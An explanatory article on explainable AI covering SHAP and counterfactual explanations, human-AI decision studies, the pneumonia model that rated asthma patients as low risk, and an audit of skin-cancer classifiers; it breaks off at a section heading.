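# Model explanations in auditing, debugging and human-machine collaboration

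## What a model explanation is and how its usefulness is measured

A model explanation is an account, for people, of why a machine-learned model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Machine-learned models learn their rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer, and those rules may consist of millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. A bank can therefore have a model that predicts defaults well even though nobody on its staff can say why one applicant scored higher than another. The research field that develops explanation methods, called explainable AI or interpretability, has grown quickly over the past decade.

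Developers have been the main users of model explanations so far. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter from 2024, cites a 2020 study in which debugging was by far the most common use. Other uses include auditing a model for fairness or safety, helping people work with it, letting people appeal decisions that affect them, and forming scientific hypotheses from what a model has learned. An explanation that suits a developer may be no use to a judge or a refused loan applicant, because they need quite different things.

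### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can read its workings directly. Examples include a short list of rules and a sum of simple curves, one per feature. *Explainability* describes a scorecard that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again. It adds up points for age at release, number of prior arrests and any prior arrest for a misdemeanour, and a judge can see that race is not an input. It is about as accurate as commercial tools whose workings are secret.

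A post hoc explanation is an approximate account, computed afterwards, of a model that people cannot read directly. Researchers disagree about whether such approximations are good enough where errors have serious consequences. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She says interpretable models can be just as accurate in most cases if developers put more work into the data. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting that argument uncritically, since the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts in a language model's calculation, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect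 how the model reaches its output.

A hypothetical lender uses a model that looks at two facts about each applicant. An applicant gets 40 points for a high income, 20 for having no past default, and a further 30 if both hold. The lender approves anyone with 45 or more. Only four scores are possible: 90 for both, 40 for high income alone, 20 for no past default alone, and 0 for neither. Anyone who sees this rule understands it completely. But suppose a neural network computes the same scores, and outsiders can only feed it applicants and see its outputs.

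Feature attribution is one way to explain a score from outside the model. It gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. LIME, an early method of this kind, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on inputs near the case being explained and reports the weights. For images, the features are pixels, and the numbers usually appear as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. If the lender's network read scanned application forms, a saliency map might highlight the box for income and perhaps also a stamp in the corner that only one branch uses.

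That stamp would be a shortcut, or spurious correlation, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no sound connection to it. If the branch served reliable borrowers in the years the data cover, the network could score well by relying on the stamp, then make errors when the branch changed its stationery. Developers often use heat maps to look for shortcuts, such as an object detector's reliance on the background of a photograph.

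A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. Ideally the change is the smallest that alters the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea for people subject to automated decisions. Its example is also a loan, in which the lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. With the invented lender, an applicant with a high income and a past default scores 40, and the counterfactual is the same person with a clean record. An applicant with neither a high income nor a clean record would need both, since either change alone leaves the score below 45.

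Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. A counterfactual can serve one of these aims without serving the others. The first applicant, for example, learns that a past default counted against them, but they can't undo it, so they have nothing to act on. A decision may also have several counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to show. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving a varied set, chosen partly by what the person can change.

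### SHAP worked through

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most common attribution method. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between an applicant's score and the average score.

SHAP starts with the average score, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the applicant. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much the expected score changes with each one. The size of a change can depend on which features are already known, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

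Suppose half of the lender's applicants have a high income and half have no past default, independently of each other. A quarter then have both, and the average score is 20 + 10 + 7.5 = 37.5. Consider an applicant with both, who scores 90. The expected score is 40 + 10 + 15 = 65 if we know only that the applicant has a high income, and 20 + 20 + 15 = 55 if we know only that the applicant has no past default.

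| Order of revealing | Step for high income | Step for no past default |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 65 − 37.5 = 27.5 | 90 − 65 = 25 |
| Default record first | 90 − 55 = 35 | 55 − 37.5 = 17.5 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 31.25 | 21.25 |

The two values sum to 52.5, which is exactly the distance from 37.5 to 90. For a model with M features the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ ( s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

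where φ(i) is the SHAP value of feature i, S runs over every set of the other features, s is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only SHAP has all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its value minus its average, with the subtraction done first.

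The 30-point bonus for having both advantages means the lender's model is not a plain sum. The average applicant gets 7.5 points of that bonus and this applicant gets all 30, a surplus of 22.5. SHAP divides the surplus equally between the two advantages. High income gets 20 for its own points plus 11.25 from the bonus, for a total of 31.25, and the clean record gets 10 plus 11.25, for a total of 21.25. Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell that a bonus exists.

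Two models can produce the same SHAP values for one applicant but make different decisions about another. A second lender's model starts everyone at −15 and adds 62.5 for high income and 42.5 for a clean record, with no bonus. An applicant with both scores 90, the average is 37.5, and the SHAP values are 31.25 and 21.25, all the same as for the first lender. But an applicant with a high income and a past default scores 40 with the first lender, who refuses, and 47.5 with the second, who approves. SHAP values also don't show how much a score would change if the applicant's record were different. If the applicant who scored 90 had defaulted once, the first lender's score would have fallen by 50 points, more than twice the 21.25 that SHAP assigns to the clean record.

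A well-known problem is that features can have equal SHAP values even when changing one would move the output further than changing another. In an example from *Shapley Sets* (2023), three independent features each average zero, and the output is the first feature plus twice the product of the other two. When all three equal 1, their SHAP values are equal, but changing the second or third would move the output twice as far as changing the first. The equal split has some intuitive appeal. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) told 34 people that a patient's risk score rose from 20 to 80 because the patient had both a cough and a fever, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split.

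The same paper offers a partial remedy, SHAP interaction values, which report the effect of each pair of features separately. For the first lender, the values would be 27.5 for income, 17.5 for the clean record and 7.5 for the pair. The pair's value is 7.5, not 30, because it measures how much more income matters once the clean record is known (35 against 27.5). For the second lender, the pair's value would be zero, so the two models would no longer look alike.

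### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Explanations often have one property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce fluent reasons for a model's outputs, but those reasons may have nothing to do with the model. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who relies on it in sentencing.

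People cannot check faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, for example by erasing the words that a heat map marks as important and seeing whether the model's output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some such test somewhere, since any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, and they argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no. The arithmetic in the SHAP values above, for example, describes the model correctly but omits the bonus. An explanation can also be informative, which *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines as ruling out some behaviour of the model on other inputs that the prediction alone does not rule out.

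### Auditors, developers and users

These properties are different from usefulness, which depends on who is using the explanation and for what. In an audit, a model's developer or an outsider examines the model and judges whether it meets a standard. The auditor succeeds if the judgement is correct. An auditor can fail by clearing a discriminatory model or by condemning a sound one, so a fair test of an audit tool needs both kinds of model.

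A developer who is debugging has to do more than reach a judgement. Debugging succeeds when the developer finds the fault and removes it, so that the model does better on the cases where the fault mattered. A heat map that makes the developer suspicious of the stamp on the application form helps, but the developer still has to establish that the stamp affects the scores, and then retrain the network so that it no longer does.

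A user, such as a doctor or loan officer, uses the model's output as advice when making a decision. Success means better decisions, and the obvious danger is overreliance, or following the model's advice when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is called underreliance. An explanation should reduce both errors by helping the user tell good advice from bad.

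For all three jobs, the basic measure is uplift, the gain in success from having a tool or explanation compared with the same worker without it. The result depends heavily on which comparison is used. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. People working alone were right 46% of the time, those with an AI recommendation 68%, and those with a recommendation and an explanation 74%. The recommendation and explanation together added 28 points over working alone, but the explanation added only 6 over the recommendation.

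A stricter test for users is complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. Without it, an organisation that cared only about accuracy would do better to use whichever of the two is more accurate on its own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used one design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

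Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two partners by 0.23. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why. In that study, 1,626 people answered sentiment and logic questions with an AI about as accurate as they were, so that neither partner would account for most of the team's performance. The teams reached complementary performance, meaning they did better than either partner alone. Explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence did, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

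Explanations may be more useful than this suggests. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled result and found that only 10 had conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. Teams given explanations without this feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the model alone. Teams given both did 0.30 better, but that estimate rests on few results and its margin of error includes zero. No study had varied the feedback itself, so the difference may have other causes. People may need to see a model fail a few times before its explanations help them predict the next failure.

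### What an explanation is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a single measure for all these uses, which is how much an explanation improves the expected quality of a decision. To apply it, an evaluator has to specify the possible states of the world, the probability of each, the available actions, and a score for each action in each state.

Their main example is a physician deciding whether to biopsy a patient. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and leaving the patient alone scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. Suppose 30 patients in 100 have the disease. A physician who knows nothing else does best by biopsying nobody, which averages 0.5 per patient. One who could tell which patients were ill would average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. So an explanation can add at most 0.15 per patient for a physician who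 already makes the best use of the 30% figure. Guo and colleagues estimated the equivalent ceiling from real hospital records and chest X-rays at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score achievable without looking at the patients.

Debugging and auditing fit the same form. For a developer, the unknown state is the correct labels of new cases, the action is the repaired model, and the score is its accuracy on those cases. Developers need to choose these carefully, because if the cases contain the same shortcut as the training data, stopping the model from using it can lower the score. For an auditor looking for a bias in a model's training data, the action is to name a bias, and the score is 1 if it is the right one.

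The framework separates three quantities. The theoretic value, the ceiling just described, is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information about a case than with none. The human-complementary value is the part of that information that people's own decisions do not already reflect. The behavioural value is the average score, in an experiment, of people who get the explanation minus the average score of people who do not. An evaluator can estimate the first two before showing anyone an explanation, and can drop a task where they are close to zero.

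An ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is a fixed function of the case and the prediction, and an ideal decision-maker already extracts all the information in both. Anyone who offers explanations therefore assumes that real people miss things in the raw information that the explanation will help them see. This assumption is often reasonable, since few people can take in an X-ray and a risk score perfectly. An auditor is in a somewhat different position, because the unknown is the model itself. Two models can give an applicant the same score of 90 for different reasons, and an attribution that separates them would give even an ideal auditor new information.

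Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies in this way. In the first, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations of book and beer reviews changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The small effect is unsurprising, because the explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements had not already captured. In the second, on deceptive hotel reviews, people did poorly alone and had more to gain. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 points, and heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with what the model computed.

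Jacovi and Goldberg imagined an extreme version of this, a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed the model's actual reasons. A loan officer might be content with such a system, but an auditor who took the highlighted words for the model's reasons would misjudge the model. An explanation's success at one job is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed at another.

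### Why trust and preference are no measure

Asking people whether an explanation helped them can give misleading results, though it is much easier than measuring their performance and many studies have done it. In the experiment on meals, Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised with explanations that showed four similar plates. Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, and 63% preferred them. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people with ingredient lists got the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 63% for people with example plates.

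Asking people to predict the AI's output, another common substitute for a real task, was no better a guide. Participants did equally well with both kinds of explanation, and this time they preferred the example plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the output forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making a decision tend to avoid that effort.

A dishonest supplier can also manufacture trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated an explanation of it that mentioned neither. The explanation matched the model's outputs closely because other features can stand in for the missing ones, and it emphasised features that people expect to matter, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when shown this explanation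 than when shown its actual rules. The explanation would score well on a survey of confidence, but it would mislead an auditor about whether the model used race and gender.

Researchers have begun to measure people's behaviour instead of their trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference, and conclude that trust scores do not measure this. They found 22 studies that measured it objectively, but these do not yet share a metric. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, so there is much less evidence about the professionals who would use explanations where mistakes have serious consequences.

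## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. Home treatment is cheaper for low-risk patients and also safer, because hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong in that project and applies a model that doctors can read to the same data.

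The project's most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

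The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. Nobody demonstrated this directly, but Caruana and colleagues infer it from the rule learner. The project's logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, had learned it too. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

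The team chose logistic regression, where they could directly change the weight on asthma, even though it was less accurate. On one of the project's datasets it had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### How a generalized additive model works

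Caruana and colleagues wanted the accuracy of the networks in a model as easy to correct as logistic regression. They used a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. Their version also includes a few terms for pairs of features:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's probability of death, β₀ is a starting score that is the same for everyone, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for features i and j together, which a doctor sees as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

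The data covered 14,199 adults, about 11% of whom died, with 46 features ranging from age and medical history to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The fitting procedure first builds the curves by adding up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much they would reduce the remaining error, and adds the best ones. Ten pairs worked best on held-out patients, so the model has 56 terms in all. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the spread between the fits to calculate error bars for each curve. Finally, they shifted every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero.

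They fitted the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They also tried a second task, predicting which discharged patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, with 195,901 training patients and 3,956 features. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
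| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The pneumonia test set contained fewer than 500 deaths, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the readable model was clearly no worse than the opaque ones, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that it performed as well as the best neural networks of the 1990s.

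A doctor reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and seeing how many points it adds to or subtracts from the total score. A total score of −2.2 corresponds to the average risk of about 10%, and each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old who is average in every other way therefore scores −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85, which corresponds to a risk of 13.6%.

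Suppose the asthma term subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure). The same 86-year-old with asthma would score −2.15, and the predicted risk would fall to 10.4%. A doctor who sees this can set the term to zero, which returns the risk to 13.6%, or change it to add 0.3, which raises the risk to 17.5%. Neither edit changes the other 55 terms.

If the features are independent and the model has no pairwise terms, the height of a feature's curve at a patient's value is exactly that feature's SHAP value for the patient, measured in points of score. But the doctor sees the whole curve, and so also knows how the model will treat every other patient.

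### What the edit repairs and what it leaves

The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive treatment, but had not confirmed it. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because of how the data were recorded. Staff had entered zero for 91% of patients, meaning either that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

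Someone still has to decide which oddities are errors. The age curve jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be noise. For asthma, the doctors knew that the sign was wrong, but they could not estimate the right number from the data because hardly any asthma patients had gone without intensive treatment. The hospital's test data could not confirm the edit either, because asthma patients in the test set had received the same care. An edited model would probably look slightly less accurate on them. Caruana and colleagues did not test whether the edited model led to better admission decisions.

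Deleting the asthma column and retraining is a flawed repair because features that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing, can take over part of its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing any feature changes the curves for those that remain. Setting the asthma term to zero without retraining leaves the other curves unchanged, but they may already contain some of the same pattern.

Removing every term that involves a feature may not remove all of the disparity linked to it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, fitted a heart-disease model, an additive model with pairwise terms, to data from a US health survey. At a single cut-off, it detected about 75% of women's past heart attacks and 89% of men's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs, and setting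 every term that involved sex to zero still left 4.3 points. The researchers closed most of the remaining gap by giving men and women different starting scores. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked equally well, even on boosted trees that people could not read, so this repair did not need a readable model.

A model's size also limits how well experts can check it. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot examine that many carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, but a dangerous pattern that affects few patients could easily rank low.

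### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The pneumonia team gave up accuracy for a model they could read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers rarely have to do this when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Being able to read the results helped more, because it led her team to errors in the data.

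Her theoretical reason for expecting this is that many different models usually fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. The argument seems plausible, since very different methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data, but it does not guarantee that a readable model exists for a given problem or that anyone can find it.

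Rudin's second argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misleads in one case in ten, and the user does not know which. This is a serious problem for explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one. The argument is less convincing against other kinds of explanation, because a statement can be incomplete without being false. For example, the counterfactual "you would have been accepted with an income of £45,000" can be true of the model and still leave out almost everything else about it.

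Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the error in post hoc explanations by applying post hoc methods to their additive model, whose true feature importances they could read directly. They scored how closely each method's ranking of features matched the true ranking, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME scored about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten. The quality of a post hoc explanation therefore depends heavily on the method and, for SHAP, on the computing time spent on it.

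Rudin proposes that regulators ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under a weaker version, anyone who introduces an opaque model would have to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. She accepts that interpretable models take more computing and more expert time to build, and that companies find it harder to profit from a model that anyone can copy.

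### The 2026 defence of post hoc explanations

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) concedes that these explanations only approximate what a model does, but argues that doctors can benefit from them anyway. It points out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet colleagues rely on them. That is true, but it doesn't help much when a model has a hidden fault. Colleagues would immediately object if a doctor said that asthma protects people from pneumonia, whereas an unfaithful explanation of a neural network that had learned the same rule might never mention asthma.

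They also argue that explanations make doctors working with AI more accurate. Their main evidence is one experiment in which saliency maps raised radiologists' accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and they acknowledge that more research is needed on when explanations help. In the pooled results from Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference on average, which suggests that such gains are not typical.

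A third benefit is what Hatherley and colleagues call functional understanding, the ability to predict how a model's output will change when the input changes. This would have helped in the pneumonia project, because a doctor who saw the predicted risk fall when asthma was added to a record would have been alarmed. But someone would have had to test asthma, pregnancy, chest pain and every other feature. The additive model shows all its curves, so no one has to guess which features to check.

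Hatherley and colleagues add that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, especially alongside information about how a system was built, what data it learned from and where it is known to fail. For the pneumonia networks, that information would have included excellent test results, which did not reveal the error about asthma. Doctors would also have needed to know that asthma patients went straight to intensive care, a detail that people tend to record only after they have found the problem.

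They reply that human explanations also carry a risk of overreliance, and that design can reduce it, for instance by making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This may well make doctors more careful, but it doesn't correct the fault in the model.

The defence mostly compares an opaque model that has explanations with the same model without them. Rudin compares the opaque model with an interpretable one, so both sides could be right. Hatherley and colleagues also grant that post hoc explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations, which the pneumonia team needed to find. Their case is strongest where no interpretable model performs well enough. Whether one does on hospital records and other tabular data is an empirical question.

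### Accuracy on tabular data in 2025 and 2026

*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, argues that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy, even on fixed benchmark datasets. *TabArena*, a newer benchmark, allows a harder test of that claim. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets by hand, kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks on tables, and set up a public leaderboard. The leaderboard includes the explainable boosting machine, a later version of the additive model with pairs. Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a method rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it on about ten datasets out of eleven.

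*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the leaderboard as of late October 2026. The last column below follows from the ratings.

| Method | Rating | Expected wins for the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,410 | 29% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 61% |
| Linear model | 988 | 82% |

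"No loss of accuracy" no longer holds as a general claim about tables. The additive model still beats random forests, as it did in 2015, but it now loses to well-tuned boosted trees more often than not, and almost always to the newest tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many other tables, often artificial ones. The ratings exaggerate some differences because they count a win however small the margin. But the leaderboard also records how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset, and the average shortfall is 21% for the additive model, 17% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular.

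An additive model can still match the best methods on some problems. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten methods of predicting who had ever had a heart attack, using data from 442,067 survey respondents. The additive model had an AUC of 0.843, and the best method, a foundation model called TabICL, had 0.844. Scoring 88,413 people took the additive model 0.1 seconds and TabICL about 19 minutes. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of method. Removing two features that usually follow a diagnosis of heart disease, an earlier angina diagnosis and a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05.

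This result is weaker support for interpretable models than it appears. Plain logistic regression scored 0.841, so the survey had little complex structure for any method to find. The study's two foundation models were also old. Their ratings on the October leaderboard, 1,246 and 1,303, were close to the additive model's and far below the leaders'.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models should struggle most where the outcome depends on three or more features at once, since they have no terms for such combinations. It adds that they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. A hospital can compare the two by fitting both kinds of model to its own records, as Rudin's weaker proposal suggests. Any gap in accuracy may overstate the benefit to patients, because learning any pattern that holds in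 those records improves a model's measured accuracy, including the link between asthma and low risk.

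## Five skin-cancer classifiers audited by dermatologists

Additive models are of little use for photographs and X-rays, because a doctor can learn nothing from the curve for a single pixel. Almost all models for medical images are neural networks, so auditors have to use post hoc explanations. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford University audited five skin-cancer classifiers. They generated counterfactual images, each altered to change a classifier's output, and asked dermatologists what had changed in the images.

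### COVID-19 detectors that relied on shortcuts

Three members of the team had already found serious faults in models that read chest X-rays. The doctoral dissertation *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) covers both projects. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in X-rays with very high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so any difference between the sources could predict the label.

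In a 2021 study, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way. They combined 408 X-rays from an online collection of mostly COVID-19 cases with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Their main network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same two sources. On images from other hospitals its AUC was 0.76, about half as far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A network trained on those other hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.70 on images from the first two sources.

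Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. An image generator trained to make positive X-rays look negative, and negative ones look positive, altered the same letters and the brightness at the edges. The groups who built the original detectors had published one to three saliency maps each, which is too few to reveal a pattern. Tests at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too.

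### The classifiers and their results on outside images

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, first described the skin-cancer audit in May 2023. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), followed in December. The team chose five classifiers:

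| Classifier | Origin | Images it was built for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Academic copy of a 2017 classifier known for "dermatologist-level" accuracy | Both kinds |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has approval for use in Europe | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Consumer phone app | Clinical |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Consumer phone app | Clinical |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition | Dermoscopic |

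Clinical images are ordinary photographs, while dermoscopic images are taken with a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of the skin. The task was to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it, such as moles.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the classifiers on 20,260 dermoscopic images, 889 clinical images from online atlases, and 282 clinical images from Stanford's clinics (the DDI dataset). Only DDI is known to contain none of the classifiers' training images. They plotted the AUCs without giving the values, but judged all five classifiers unsatisfactory on DDI.

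The poor results do not show what went wrong. DDI includes many patients with dark skin and some rare diseases. Doctors had also biopsied every lesion in it, so difficult cases are probably over-represented. A classifier could do badly for any of these reasons, or because it had learned a shortcut that did not work at Stanford.

### Why saliency maps were not enough

A saliency map helps when a classifier's shortcut is a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but in skin images many relevant features occupy the same pixels. A mole's darkness, number of colours and pigment pattern all overlap, and the tint of the lighting affects the whole picture. A map that highlights the mole therefore does not show which of its properties raised the classifier's output.

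DeGrave and colleagues tried three kinds of saliency map, including a version of SHAP that took about an hour per image. They learned only that the competition classifier probably responded to the lesion, and the three methods sometimes disagreed even on that. Counterfactual versions of the same images were more specific, showing that darker pigment, redness, extra colours and a bluish-white film over the lesion all tended to raise the output. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, which applies a similar method to microscope slides of tumours, adds that people can overrate a model when they read its heat maps, because they tend to see what they expect.

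### How the generator makes a benign and a malignant version

The team trained a separate image generator against each classifier, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. The generator receives a real image and a target output, and produces an altered image. Training adjusts the generator to make this sum as small as possible:

L = L(real) + L(target) + 3 × L(same)

L(real) is small when a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish the generated images from real ones. L(target) is small when the classifier's output for the altered image is close to the target. L(same) is small when the generator can recover the original image, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method's inventors had given this last term a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight until they could see the alterations, so the size of the changes partly depends on the weight they chose.

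For each real image, they had the generator make one version with a target classifier output of 0.05 (almost certainly benign) and another with a target of 0.95 (almost certainly malignant). Comparing these two versions is safer than comparing either with the original. For example, if the generator slightly blurs every image, both versions will be blurred, and the dermatologists will not mistake the blur for something the classifier uses.

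A generator may also cause a subtler problem by altering features that accompany melanoma but don't affect the classifier's output. In the original method, the discriminator compared each altered image with real images that had received a similar output, so the generator tended to copy everything typical of that group. The team changed the discriminator to compare altered images with real images of every kind.

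They tested this change with an artificial red dot. They trained a classifier on images without dots, then added a dot to every melanoma image used to train the generator. The original method altered the dot, which would have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the classifier used it. The revised method did not alter it. This is good evidence that the revision removes one source of such errors, although the test covered only one simple artefact.

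### What the dermatologists recorded

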